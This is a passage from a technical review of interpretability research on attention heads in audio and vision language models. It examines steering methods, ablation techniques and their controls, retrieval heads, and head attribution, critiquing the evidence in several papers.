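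Suppose only two heads are used, with correlations of +0.2 and −0.1, and they give the audio 0.5 and 0.3 of their attention. The listening score is (0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.3)/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 0.23. If the second head's attention to the audio drops to 0.1, the score rises to 0.30. The score can therefore rise when the heads pay less attention to the audio.

Among 1,024 candidate heads, some will correlate with correctness by chance. Even if none were related to correctness, about 20 would have an absolute correlation above 0.17 in a calibration set of 200 questions, or above 0.07 in a set of 1,000. The paper gives neither the size of its calibration set nor the correlations. But Glazer and colleagues tested the score on separate questions, where it predicted correct answers substantially better than scores built from random heads. Chance correlations would not have carried over to new questions,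 so the selected heads hold some information about when the model is right.

### The comparison with silence

Glazer and colleagues ran each question a second time with silence of the same length to see whether the recording affected the answer. This kept the number of audio tokens the same, so the even-spread baseline did not change. The listening score was higher on questions where replacing the recording with silence changed the model's choice (p < 0.001).

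Adding silence to a prompt can change a model's answers. Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, gave audio models written problems that needed no recording, then added five seconds of silence. For Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, accuracy on arithmetic stayed at 79.15 per cent, but about a tenth of the answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Noise had about the same effect. They did not test Qwen2-Audio, but if it behaves similarly, some answers in the comparison changed because of the silence rather than the content of the recording.

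Leaving the audio out avoids this problem, but it shortens the input and shifts the positions of the remaining tokens. Running both comparisons would show how much the choice matters.

### Two ways to steer

Glazer and colleagues used the selected heads to steer the models towards the audio in two ways. The head-level version subtracts each selected head's output on silence from its output on the real recording. It then averages these differences over the selected heads in each layer and adds a multiple of the average to the residual stream at that layer.

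The layer-guided version uses the heads only to choose layers. If $\mathbf{x}_l$ is the residual stream at the last prompt token after layer $l$, the steering vector is

$$\mathbf{s} = \sum_{l} w_l \left(\mathbf{x}_l^{\text{audio}} - \mathbf{x}_l^{\text{silence}}\right), \qquad \mathbf{x}^{*} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{final}}^{\text{audio}} + \beta\,\mathbf{s}$$

The weight $w_l$ is the fraction of the selected heads that are in layer $l$, so a layer with 5 of the 20 heads gets a weight of 0.25. The strength $\beta$ comes from the calibration set. The model predicts its answer from $\mathbf{x}^{*}$.

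This resembles Deng and Yang's correction for invented objects. If all the weight were on the last layer, the model's next-token scores would be, apart from a final normalisation step, $(1+\beta)z_{\text{audio}} - \beta z_{\text{silence}}$, which has the same form.

The table shows accuracy on MMAU's 1,000-question subset, with 20 heads wherever heads were selected. The figures for the layers of random heads are the unsteered scores plus the reported gains.

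| Steering | Qwen2-Audio-7B | R1-AQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.20% | 64.50% |
| Head-level, random heads | 49.42% | 64.02% |
| Head-level, selected heads | 54.30% | 67.80% |
| Best single layer | 53.82% | 65.21% |
| Layers of random heads | 51.4% | 66.5% |
| Layers of selected heads | 57.25% | 69.40% |

Selecting 10 or 30 heads made little difference. The gains for Qwen2-Audio were 7.2 and 7.4 percentage points, compared with 8.0 for 20 heads.

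### Doubts about the starting point

The unsteered scores may not be comparable with the others. For Qwen2-Audio, the overall score and the separate scores for speech, sound and music match those of Sakshi and colleagues to two decimal places. For R1-AQA, all four match those of Li, Liu and colleagues. Both teams scored written answers, whereas Glazer and colleagues compared the model's scores for the four option labels. Two methods would be unlikely to agree exactly on eight numbers, so the unsteered scores probably come from the earlier papers. If so, some of the gain could come from the change in scoring method.

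The way answers are scored can affect measured accuracy more than steering does. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, used a language model to recognise correct answers that a simple text match would miss. With this scoring, Qwen2-Audio reached 63.9 per cent on the same subset of MMAU without any steering, well above the steered result of 57.25 per cent.

The comparisons with random heads are more reliable because both results should have been scored the same way. In these comparisons, the benefit of layer-guided steering falls to about six points for Qwen2-Audio and three for R1-AQA. The head-level benefit hardly changes, at about five points for Qwen2-Audio and four for R1-AQA.

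Accuracy can vary a great deal between random sets of heads, though. In *Inherited Heads*, which steers models in a different way, five random sets of the same size gave accuracies up to 64 percentage points apart in one model and 2.5 points in another. Glazer and colleagues do not report how much accuracy varied between their random sets.

### Layers or heads

The layer-guided version gives the best results but provides the least information about individual heads. The residual stream accumulates every component's output, so the steering vector includes output from hundreds of heads that the method did not select. The vector also does not change any head's attention.

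The comparison with random heads doesn't settle whether the choice of heads matters, because the two sets are spread over different layers. The 20 selected heads of Qwen2-Audio are in nine layers, all between 14 and 26. Twenty random heads would fall in about 15 of the 32 layers on average, including the earliest ones, where the difference between a recording and silence may be of little use for the answer. A steering vector built from all the layers between 14 and 26, with equal weights, might work just as well. The experiment does support the weaker claim that the selected heads are in layers where the difference is useful.

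Head-level steering is better evidence about the heads themselves because it adds only the selected heads' output. It worked better than steering with random heads in both models, which suggests that the selected heads' output contains information from the recording that helps with the answer. A control with random heads from the same layers would strengthen this evidence, since heads in the middle of the model may generally carry more of this information than those at either end.

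### Heads that attend less when the model is right

The selection ignores the sign of the correlation, so a head can qualify by attending less to the audio when the model answers correctly. Such a head might attend to the answer options, or collect content that other heads have already copied onto text tokens. Calling it an audio specialist would be misleading. The paper does not report how many of the 20 heads have negative correlations.

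The listening score subtracts the attention of the negative heads, but both kinds of steering treat negative and positive heads the same way. The head-level version amplifies their outputs equally. Steering the two groups separately would show whether the negative heads increase the gain, reduce it or have no effect.

The selection also seems to depend on the model. Layers 21 and 23 each contain at least one of Qwen2-Audio's top ten heads but none of R1-AQA's top 30. This is surprising because the two models are closely related, and the image heads matched closely even in Park and colleagues' two models, which share only a text backbone. R1-AQA's extra training may have changed what the heads do. It certainly changed which questions the model gets right, and that alone could reorder the correlations.

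### Easy questions

Attention to the audio can correlate with correct answers without causing them. For example, some questions may be easy and also happen to draw more attention to the audio.

The text of many MMAU questions gives the answer away. For example, one asks for the source of a "moo" sound. In tests by Foo and colleagues, Qwen2-Audio scored 38.3 per cent without the recordings, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Text-only models scored lower, between 16 and 30 per cent, on *MMAU-Pro* (2025), a harder benchmark with more answer options. But Foo and colleagues found that audio models still kept an average of 72 per cent of their accuracy on its multiple-choice questions without the recordings.

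Glazer and colleagues found that the listening score is higher on questions where replacing the audio with silence changes the model's answer. This is evidence against this version of the objection, because if the score were high mainly on questions that the model can answer from the text, it should be highest where silence leaves the answer unchanged.

The effect of a clear, distinctive sound is harder to rule out as an explanation. Such a sound could attract attention, make the question easy and lead the model to answer differently than it would with silence, even if the selected heads contributed nothing. The score would then be a good indicator of when the model is using the recording, but not evidence that it does so through these heads.

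The mix of questions could also create a correlation. Suppose half the calibration questions concern speech and half concern environmental sounds, and the model answers 42 per cent of the speech questions and 55 per cent of the environmental sound questions correctly, roughly Qwen2-Audio's published scores. A head that gives 0.2 of its attention to every speech recording and 0.4 to every environmental sound would have a correlation of about 0.13 with correctness, even though its attention doesn't predict correctness within either group. Recording length could have a similar effect, because attention mass tends to grow with the number of audio tokens. Calculating the correlations within each type of question, for recordings of similar length, would remove both problems.

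Glazer and colleagues used head-level steering to add more of the selected heads' output, which improved accuracy, but they did not disable the heads to test whether the models need them. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the heads are useful for monitoring and steering a model than that the model depends on them.

### Different heads for words and sounds

Selecting one set of heads for all of MMAU assumes that the same heads help with speech, environmental sounds and music. A head whose attention rises with accuracy on speech but falls with accuracy on music could have an overall correlation near zero, in which case the selection would miss it.

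*HeadRouter* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that which heads are useful depends on the task. The method discards audio tokens early to reduce the computation audio models need. To decide which tokens matter, it takes the attention from the text to each audio token in an early layer and averages it over the heads, weighting some heads more than others.

They estimated two sets of weights by ablating heads, one from tasks about the content of speech, such as transcription, and the other from acoustic tasks, such as detecting sound events, classifying music or estimating a speaker's age. Each set worked best on its own kind of task.

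He and colleagues also measured how concentrated each head's attention was, using the same entropy formula as Bi and colleagues. They call this measure selectivity, although it does not depend on which part of the recording the question asks about. In the 16 heads they examined in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, attention was fairly diffuse and similar across heads on speech-content tasks, but on acoustic tasks a few heads had much more concentrated attention than the rest.

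This difference lets the method choose its weights without being told the task. It calculates the standard deviation of concentration across the heads, then shifts towards the speech-content weights when the deviation is low and the acoustic weights when it is high. Using 40 per cent of the audio tokens, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B transcribed speech with 88.8 per cent word accuracy, compared with 94.7 per cent using all the tokens and 82.2 per cent when the kept tokens were spaced evenly through the recording. Giving every head the same weight gave worse results overall, especially when the method discarded most of the tokens.

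The evidence comes from one early layer, and the pruning results test how well the heads' attention identifies useful tokens, not what the heads output. It does not show that the heads Glazer and colleagues selected, in much later layers of another model, divide in the same way. However, their steering helped some kinds of audio more than others. Qwen2-Audio gained 14.1 percentage points on speech but only about 5 on sound and music, while R1-AQA gained most on sound, at 7.5 points. Qwen2-Audio had the most room to improve on speech, where it started at 42 per cent.

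*AHAMask* provides separate evidence that the useful heads vary by task. It masks some of the heads in an audio model's backbone so that the model performs a particular acoustic task without written instructions, and each task requires a different mask.

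## Testing candidate heads by ablation

To test whether a model relies on the heads identified from attention scores, researchers disable those heads, run the model again and measure how much accuracy it loses. What the loss means depends on how they disable the heads and what they compare the result with.

### What each kind of ablation removes

The vector that a head adds at token $i$ has two parts, one from the image or audio tokens $\mathcal{M}$ and one from all the other tokens:

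$$W_O r_i = W_O \sum_{j \in \mathcal{M}} A_{ij} v_j \; + \; W_O \sum_{j \notin \mathcal{M}} A_{ij} v_j$$

Zero ablation sets a head's whole output vector to zero, so the head contributes nothing from any modality. Setting all of the head's attention weights to zero after the softmax has the same effect.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a reference set of inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting the output into this average and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, but mean ablation removes only the deviation. If the average has a length of about 10 and the deviation about 1, zero ablation changes the residual stream about ten times as much as mean ablation.

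Mean ablation deletes information that varies across the reference set but keeps whatever is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. If every reference photograph shows a dog, the average output can still carry the information that a dog is present. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another randomly chosen input instead of an average.

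Attention blocking leaves the head running but stops it from attending to the image or recording. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) does this by adding minus infinity, before the softmax, to the scores that link the chosen query tokens to the image tokens. The softmax then sets the corresponding attention weights to zero and rescales the others to sum to one. The paper blocks attention in every head at once, but the same edit works on a single head.

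The rescaling also increases how much text content the head writes. In the earlier eight-token example, head A gave 0.80 of its attention to the image, 0.10 to the start token and 0.10 to the question. After blocking, the start token and the question receive 0.50 each, so the head writes five times as much text content as before. A researcher can avoid this by setting the image weights to zero after the softmax and leaving the other weights unchanged, which removes exactly the first sum in the formula.

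The result of an ablation also depends on which query tokens lose access to the image. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* retains the keys and values computed before blocking began, so if blocking starts at the answer, any image content that heads have already copied onto the question is still available. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies head ablation to selected text or image tokens, which helps locate where in the input a head's contribution matters.

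### Why zeroing a head can mislead

Later layers learned to work with a residual stream that contains every head's usual output. A head may never output anything close to zero in normal use, so zeroing it can put later layers into states they never encountered in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that this could happen even when the zeroed component is irrelevant to the task. In its experiments on reducing a model to the parts needed for one task, zero ablation required keeping more components than mean ablation did.

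A drop in accuracy after zeroing a head's output could mean that the model needed information from the head, or only that it needed the head's usual constant contribution. Zeroing can also hide a head's importance, because other heads may compensate for the missing one.

Mean ablation disturbs the model less than zeroing, but both remove what the head copies from text as well as from images. If a head finds whichever part of the input the question mentions, whether a sentence or a region of a photograph, either method would reduce accuracy on image questions and make the head look like a visual specialist. Only attention blocking tests the head's use of the image separately.

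When Kadir and Sonntag blocked 400 random heads from attending to the image, the probability of a correct answer fell by only 0.01 on the image questions they were studying. When they blocked the same heads from attending to text, accuracy fell by 0.78 on questions that the model could answer from text. Zeroing those heads would have removed both kinds of attention, and most of the damage could have come from losing attention to text.

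A programming error can also make an ablation meaningless. The output projection mixes the results of all the heads in a layer, so zeroing a slice of the vector after this step removes a little of every head instead of the whole of one. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this mistake with the correct method on a copying task. The head effects from the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

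### The comparisons a test needs

Disabling any group of heads may do some harm, so researchers also disable random heads for comparison. The random heads should come from the same layers as the candidates, because layers differ in how much disturbance they tolerate. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) found that models were highly sensitive to changes in early layers, while changes in middle or late layers usually had little effect. If the candidates are in sensitive layers and the random heads are spread through the model, the candidates will look important regardless of their function.

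One random set of heads is not enough for comparison, because results can vary widely depending on whether a set happens to include a crucial head. The number of sets also limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. If the candidates were no different from random heads, the chance that ablating them would do more damage than ablating any of 20 random sets would be 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. With 1,000 sets, it would be about 0.1 per cent.

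*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* chose its top five heads on one part of the data and tested them on another. For comparison, it drew control heads 1,000 times, both from the whole model and from matching layers. Ablating the five heads did more damage than ablating either kind of control (p = 0.001 for both), but the evidence that they were specific to the copying task was not robust, so passing a strict test of importance does not show that a head is a specialist.

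Disabling a head that specialises in images should harm answers to image questions but not to text questions, so researchers also need a comparable text-only task. Looking up a fact in a long passage is a fairer match for finding an object in a photograph than completing a common phrase is, because the model may be able to complete the phrase with very little attention to the input.

*Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) sorts heads by visual and linguistic functions, masks the top heads for one function and tests the model on another. This could distinguish heads that specialise in one function from heads that the model needs for several. The paper counts only questions that the model originally answered correctly, so any drop in accuracy must come from the masking. But accuracy then starts at 100 per cent and can only fall, so masking would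 look harmful even if it corrected as many answers as it spoiled across the full set of questions. Random heads therefore have to be masked and tested on the same questions for comparison.

Finally, researchers should check that the model still produces a usable answer. In a study of heads that decide which modality to follow, *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) required any drop in answers based on one modality to be accompanied by a rise in answers based on the other. This rules out heads whose removal just garbles the text. When Shanbhag and colleagues ablated 50 of PaliGemma-3B's vision heads, the model often gave plausible but visually wrong answers, such as naming a common kind of object instead of the one pictured, as one would expect if it had lost only visual information. Ablating five heads had already made its captions worse.

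*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) combines several of these controls in a study of how models compare two images. In selected heads, it blocked only the attention from the second image's tokens to those of the first. Accuracy on a 1,000-item test fell by 15.2 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 24.2 points in InternVL3.5-8B. In each model, this drop was larger than those produced by at least 19 of 20 random sets of heads from the same layers. Blocking the selected heads' attention within the second image had a much smaller effect, so general damage to those heads does not explain the result.

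The paper also tested two milder edits that don't change a head's total attention to the first image. One spreads the attention evenly over the image's tokens, and the other shuffles it among them. Comparing these edits with full blocking can show whether a head needs to attend to particular parts of the image or just to the image as a whole.

### The early heads of LLaVA-1.5

Bi and colleagues divided each model's layers into early, middle and late thirds. In each third, they removed the 20 heads with the highest visual scores, then 20 random heads for comparison. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy LLaVA-1.5-7B lost on MMBench, POPE and Q-Bench, which tests low-level visual perception.

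| Heads removed | MMBench | POPE | Q-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20, early layers | 24.4 | 28.2 | 20.9 |
| Top 20, middle layers | 11.9 | 15.3 | 10.4 |
| Top 20, late layers | 6.6 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Random 20, early layers | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Random 20, middle layers | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Random 20, late layers | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

In each third of the model's layers, removing the top heads did more damage than removing random ones. Early layers are not fragile enough to explain the result alone, because removing 20 random early heads lowered the POPE score by only 4 points.

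The random heads may still not match the top heads closely in depth. The early third of this model spans about 11 layers, and the scoring formula gives extra weight to the first ones. The top 20 heads could be concentrated in one or two layers while the random 20 are spread across all 11. If the first two layers are especially sensitive, this difference in placement alone could produce much of the gap.

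POPE's questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that could not see the picture should still get about half of them right. Removing the top 20 early heads left LLaVA-1.5-7B at 57 per cent, which is consistent with losing most of the visual information. But when Bi and colleagues removed the top 50, accuracy in the two models they tested fell to between 10 and 16 per cent. This is well below half, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers. Removing 100 lower-ranked early heads reduced accuracy similarly, to between 11 and 20 per cent.

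The exact figures are uncertain because the paper's two sets of results disagree. One lists an unmasked POPE accuracy of 85.27 per cent for LLaVA-1.5, and the other lists it for LLaVA-1.6. Removing the top 20 early heads from the model with this accuracy lowers its score by 28.2 points in one set and 41.5 in the other. Some drops for lower-ranked heads also match those for top heads to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

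The large gap between top and random early heads appears in both sets, so some early heads probably do matter much more than others. Bi and colleagues did not measure text-only ability, so these heads are important but not necessarily specialists.

### Heads that find evidence in long documents

*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* looked for heads that find a relevant item in a long mixture of text and images. Each example in its test data, MM-NIAH, contains one such item (the "needle") among many irrelevant passages and pictures. The needle can be a sentence, a picture, or a sentence shown as an image. Each head's score is its attention mass on the needle, averaged over the question tokens.

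The method then replaces the question with "N/A", recalculates the score and subtracts the new score from the original. This removes attention that the needle would get whatever the user asked. In a made-up example, one head gives the needle 0.20 of its attention with the real question and 0.15 with "N/A", while another gives it 0.08 and 0. The calibrated scores are 0.05 and 0.08, so the second head ranks higher. The top 5 per cent of heads, or 58 in Qwen3-VL-8B, count as multimodal retrieval heads.

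The paper tested the candidate heads by setting all their attention weights to zero, which is equivalent to zeroing their output. This did much more damage when applied during both prompt processing and answer generation than during answer generation alone. The heads therefore do part of their work before the model begins to answer.

The main experiment used realistic documents instead of hidden needles. It masked the heads that ranked in the top 5 per cent for any of four retrieval tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 48.2 to 5.7 per cent on MMLongBench-Doc, which asks about long documents, and from 71.2 to 8.9 per cent on SlideVQA, which asks about slides. Masking random heads instead lowered the scores to 32.2 and 52.6 per cent. The selected heads clearly matter more, but masking random heads caused a drop roughly a third as large, so much of the drop may be unrelated to retrieval.

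In the MM-NIAH task with image needles, masking random heads did more damage when they came from the same layers as the retrieval heads. Accuracy was 55.0 per cent without masking, 35.7 per cent with 58 random heads masked, and 22.8 per cent when the random heads were layer-matched. Masking the retrieval heads themselves reduced it to zero. Masking layer-matched random heads was therefore enough to lose 32 of the 55 points. The document tests have no layer-matched comparison, and the paper doesn't report how much the results varied between random draws in either experiment.

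The paper checked for broken output. On MMLongBench-Doc, masking the top 5 per cent of heads for image retrieval made 6 per cent of answers repeat the same phrase or characters until the length limit. Masking the top 10 per cent raised this to 28 per cent, so the paper used the smaller set. With the top 5 per cent masked, accuracy was only 10 per cent, so repetition in 6 per cent of answers can't explain most of the failures.

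A further experiment blocked only the heads' attention to the needle from the question and the answer. Accuracy still fell to zero with image needles, and from 100 to 20.6 per cent with text needles. This is the best evidence that the heads carry the information they attend to, because general damage to the model is much less likely when the heads can still attend to everything else.

The drop with text needles also shows that the method finds heads that retrieve text. But each task used its own list of heads, so this experiment doesn't test whether the heads for image needles are also necessary for text. The paper didn't include a text-only task either.

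Some of the paper's published failures suggest that masking all four lists together impairs the model's use of text. One question states a gas turbine's efficiency in words, but the masked model listed the efficiency as missing information. The paper attributes this failure to the diagram. In another question, the text says that a table contains the integers from 1 to 9, but the model filled it with numbers up to 27. These are only individual examples, but both errors contradict the written question, so a loss of vision alone can't explain them. The evidence supports the existence of important retrieval heads, at least some of which serve text, but does not establish a group that serves only images.

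### What even attention leaves in place

*Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads* uses almost the same scoring rule, but without the "N/A" correction. A CoRe (context-aware retrieval) head attends strongly from the question to the relevant visual content. The paper masked 5, 10, 20 or 30 of these heads and tested the models on long documents from MMLongBench.

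Masking five top-ranked heads reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B from 45.3 to 27.0 per cent and that of LLaVA-OneVision from 16.4 to 10.6 per cent. With 30 masked, both models scored below 7 per cent. Masking random heads reduced accuracy less, and masking the lowest-ranked heads reduced it least. The 18-point loss in Qwen3-VL-4B is striking, but the LLaVA-OneVision results add little because its accuracy was already so low.

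According to the paper's pseudocode, the method sets a head's scores to zero before the softmax, rather than zeroing the head's output. Equal scores produce equal weights, so the head attends evenly to everything. In a long document made up mostly of page images, it would still output an average of mostly visual content. The experiment therefore tests whether the model needs these heads to select the right content, which is a narrower question than whether it needs them at all. Taken literally, the pseudocode also overwrites the causal mask, which would let the ablated heads draw on later tokens and could cause some additional damage.

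Making a head spread its attention evenly does not necessarily break a model. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) did this, with the causal mask in place, to selected heads in 59 models trained on a grammatical task. All 59 kept perfect accuracy on sentences like those they were trained on. That task is much simpler than reading a long document, but the result makes it less likely that the CoRe drop comes only from the ablation method.

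The CoRe paper also describes something close to the reverse experiment, intended to make models faster. A few CoRe heads could attend to the whole input, while the others could attend only to nearby tokens and a few initial ones. With only 1.7 per cent of heads unrestricted, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62.8 per cent on a set of tasks about long videos, compared with 65.8 per cent normally. This suggests that a small number of heads can provide most of the long-range attention the model needs while it reads a video. However, every head regained full access when the model began to answer, and the results do not include a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen heads left unrestricted.

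None of these experiments measured performance on text-only tasks. Selecting relevant content from a long input is useful for text too, so the results show that CoRe heads are important but not that they specialise in visual input.

### Well-formed answers with the wrong box

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, used a task in which wrong answers are more informative about what went wrong. (This team is different from the two Park-led teams in earlier sections.) They gave models a photograph and a description of one object, and asked for the coordinates of a box around that object. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered together.

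One study scored each head by adding up its attention to the image tokens inside the ground-truth box while the model wrote its answer, then averaging over 200 examples. It called the 20 highest-scoring heads Visual Retrieval Heads. Measuring attention from the answer identified important heads better than measuring it from the prompt. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking the top 20 heads reduced accuracy to 20.4 per cent with answer-based scores and 51.1 per cent with prompt-based scores.

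Park and colleagues masked heads by zeroing their output. The table shows accuracy on RefCOCO, a standard collection of object descriptions.

| Model | No masking | 20 random heads | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 86.1% | 79.3% | 9.7% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3% | 91.1% | 84.1% | 33.4% | 20.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6% | 92.5% | 50.7% | 12.4% | 8.8% |
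| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5% | 88.9% | 83.6% | 64.5% | 32.1% |

Seven other models showed the same pattern, with accuracy between 5.0 and 21.4 per cent after masking. The drop can be abrupt. Masking five heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered accuracy by 7 points, and masking five more lowered it by another 70.

Park and colleagues then sorted the failures of Qwen2.5-VL-7B into two types: answers the software could not read because they were not in the form of a box, and valid boxes in the wrong place. Masking the Visual Retrieval Heads greatly increased the number of misplaced boxes, while unreadable answers stayed rare. The model could still follow the instruction and write coordinates in the correct format, but it no longer found the object. The failures are therefore unlikely to come from a general collapse of the kind that probably affected Bi and colleagues' models.

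The heads also mattered for tasks that did not require a bounding box. Park and colleagues ablated the heads they had found on RefCOCO and tested four models on seven sets of questions about colours, positions, counting and mathematics with pictures. Accuracy fell by 9 to 41 points. Ablating random heads had effects ranging from a 5-point loss to a 3-point gain. In Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, accuracy on questions about single objects in a scene fell from 78.2 to 36.9 per cent, but only to 76.4 per cent with random heads.

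The random heads were not matched by layer to the Visual Retrieval Heads, which weakens the comparison. All 20 Visual Retrieval Heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B are between layers 14 and 19, and 13 of them are in just two layers. A random set of 20 would have only one or two heads in those two layers on average. Layer matching considerably increased the damage from ablating random heads in the MM-NIAH experiment, so it might do so here. But the increase would have to be enormous to explain a drop from 86 to 7.5 per cent.

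Park and colleagues did not test the masked models on text-only tasks either. A valid box shows that the model can still produce a familiar format, but not that it can still look up a fact in a passage. The heads' positions give some reason to doubt that they are purely visual. Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B have text backbones from the same Llama-3 family but different image encoders and training. Masking the heads found in LLaVA-NeXT reduced Magma's accuracy from 68.8 to zero per cent, and masking those found in Magma reduced LLaVA-NeXT's from 85.8 to 5.8 per cent. This fits the earlier evidence that the text backbone largely determines which heads attend to images. If these heads found information in text before any visual training, and still do, zeroing them should harm that ability too.

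## Why the heads with the most attention may not matter most

In the ablations described so far, researchers mostly used attention to choose which heads to disable. They could instead rank heads without using attention, by disabling each one in turn and measuring how much the answer worsens. Kim, Kang and colleagues tried this with little success in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*.

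Kim and colleagues studied ten models from the LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Each model had to name the main object in a photograph in one word. They used 200 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and kept only cases the model got right. They recorded the model's score for the right word before the final softmax, rescaled so that the intact model scores 1 and a model with every head ablated scores 0.

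The ablation changes only what text tokens can copy from the image. It replaces the image's keys and values with averages from 100 other photographs. A head can still attend to something image-like and copy from text, but it receives no information about the original image.

In 80 per cent of cases, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5 per cent of the score. Kim and colleagues suspect that several heads carry the same content and that others compensate when one is missing, either of which would make an important head look dispensable. Researchers have seen such compensation, known as self-repair, in text models.

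### Ablating most of the heads at once

To get around this, Kim and colleagues disabled heads in large random groups, a method they call head attribution. It works on one photograph at a time.

1. Ablate a random 75 per cent of the heads and record the score of the right word.
2. Repeat this 10,000 times with a new random selection each time.
3. Describe each run by a list of ones and zeros, where $x_n$ is 1 if head $n$ was intact and 0 if it was ablated.
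4. Fit a linear model to 80 per cent of the runs: $$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_n \theta_n x_n$$
5. Check its predictions on the remaining 20 per cent.

The coefficient $\theta_n$ estimates how much head $n$ adds to the score when the head is intact. The fitting method pulls the coefficients of unhelpful heads towards zero.

A made-up example shows why this method finds heads that single ablations miss. Suppose either of two heads can supply the word "dog", so the score is 1 if at least one of them is intact and 0 if both are ablated. Ablating either one alone changes nothing. But if each head has a one-quarter chance of being left intact in a run, the average score is 1 when head A is intact and 0.25 when it is not. Head A therefore gets a coefficient of 0.75, and so does head B. If each run ablated only an eighth of the heads, both coefficients would shrink to 0.125. This fits Kim and colleagues'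 finding that ablating more than half of the heads gave better rankings than ablating fewer.

The drawback is that the coefficients describe a badly damaged model. In the example, the fitted model predicts a score of 1.56 with both heads intact, but the true score is 1.

On the held-out runs, the linear model explained between 77 per cent (InternVL2.5-8B) and 92 per cent (InternVL2.5-1B) of the variation in the score, a close fit for such a simple model. But those runs also had three quarters of the heads ablated, so the fit does not show that the coefficients would predict the effect of removing a few heads from an intact model.

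### Heads that suffice and heads that must go

To test the coefficients for faithfulness, Kim and colleagues ablated every head, then restored them one by one, highest coefficient first, until the score passed 0.8. To test for completeness, they ablated heads in the same order until the score fell below 0.2. A good ranking should need few heads in both tests.

In all ten models, head attribution needed fewer heads than three other rankings: random order, image attention mass averaged over the text tokens, and the effect of ablating each head alone.

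The comparison favoured the coefficients over attention mass. The coefficients came from 10,000 ablations on the same photograph, using the same kind of ablation as the test, whereas attention mass comes from one ordinary run, so its worse result is unsurprising. However, the ranking from single ablations also used the same kind of ablation as the test and still did worse than the coefficients, which supports the case for disabling heads in groups.

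A fairly small group of heads is enough to identify the object (faithfulness), but a researcher has to disable a much larger group before the model fails (completeness). The gap grew with model size, so larger models seem to have more spare routes from image to answer.

### No clear link with image attention

Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between a head's coefficient and its image attention mass in any of the models. In the LLaVA models, many early-layer heads had high attention mass but coefficients near zero. Kim and colleagues suggest that these heads do processing that only text needs, because the image encoder has already done the equivalent for images.

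The even-spread baseline may explain part of this. With 576 image tokens and about 20 text tokens in the question, LLaVA-1.5 would give well over 90 per cent of its attention to the image if it spread attention evenly. Kim and colleagues did not correct for this, remove attention sinks or weight attention by the size of the values. Their result is therefore evidence against using raw attention mass, but a corrected measure might do better.

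Attention was a better indicator of importance for image tokens than for heads. Kim and colleagues applied the same procedure to image tokens, ablating a random 75 per cent of them in each run. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correlation between a token's coefficient and the attention it received was 0.70. But this included only attention from heads that head attribution had already identified as important, weighted by their coefficients. Attention maps seem to be a reasonable guide to which patches matter once one knows which heads to look at.

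The coefficients changed little across nine rephrasings of the question. Their average similarity to the original coefficients never fell below 0.91, where 1 means the same pattern. They depended more on what the photograph showed. Some heads mattered for almost every picture, while others mattered only for certain kinds of object, and similar heads mattered for pictures of related objects. Averaging over a mixed set of pictures will therefore lower the ranking of these object-specific heads.

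### The early heads of LLaVA-1.5 again

These results seem to contradict Bi and colleagues, who found that removing 20 top-scoring heads did the most damage in the early layers. Both teams studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, but their experiments differed in almost every other way.

| | Bi and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the ablation removes | The whole head | Only what text tokens copy from the image |
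| How heads are disabled | 20 chosen heads in one third of the layers | Random groups from all layers |
| Task | Multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions | Naming the main object |
| Measure | Accuracy | Score of the right word |

The early heads may matter for something other than carrying image content to the text, which would reconcile the two findings, though neither team tested this. They might help pass information between image tokens or combine the words of the question. Removing a whole head stops both, while Kim and colleagues' ablation leaves both in place. The difference between the tasks is also consistent with this explanation, because a multiple-choice question requires the model to read several options, while naming the main object in a picture requires very little reading.

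The two studies' findings are more consistent for the rest of the model. Kim and colleagues place the important heads in the "middle to later layers", and in their worked examples (photographs of a dog, a boat and a doughnut), the five highest-ranked heads were always in layers 14 to 20. These layers are in Bi and colleagues' middle third, where removing the top 20 heads also did substantial damage. In the last third, Bi and colleagues could remove up to 100 heads without much effect.

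A direct test would be to replace only the image keys and values that text tokens receive in Bi and colleagues' early heads. If accuracy stayed high, the earlier damage must have come from something else those heads do.

### Two rankings of the same heads

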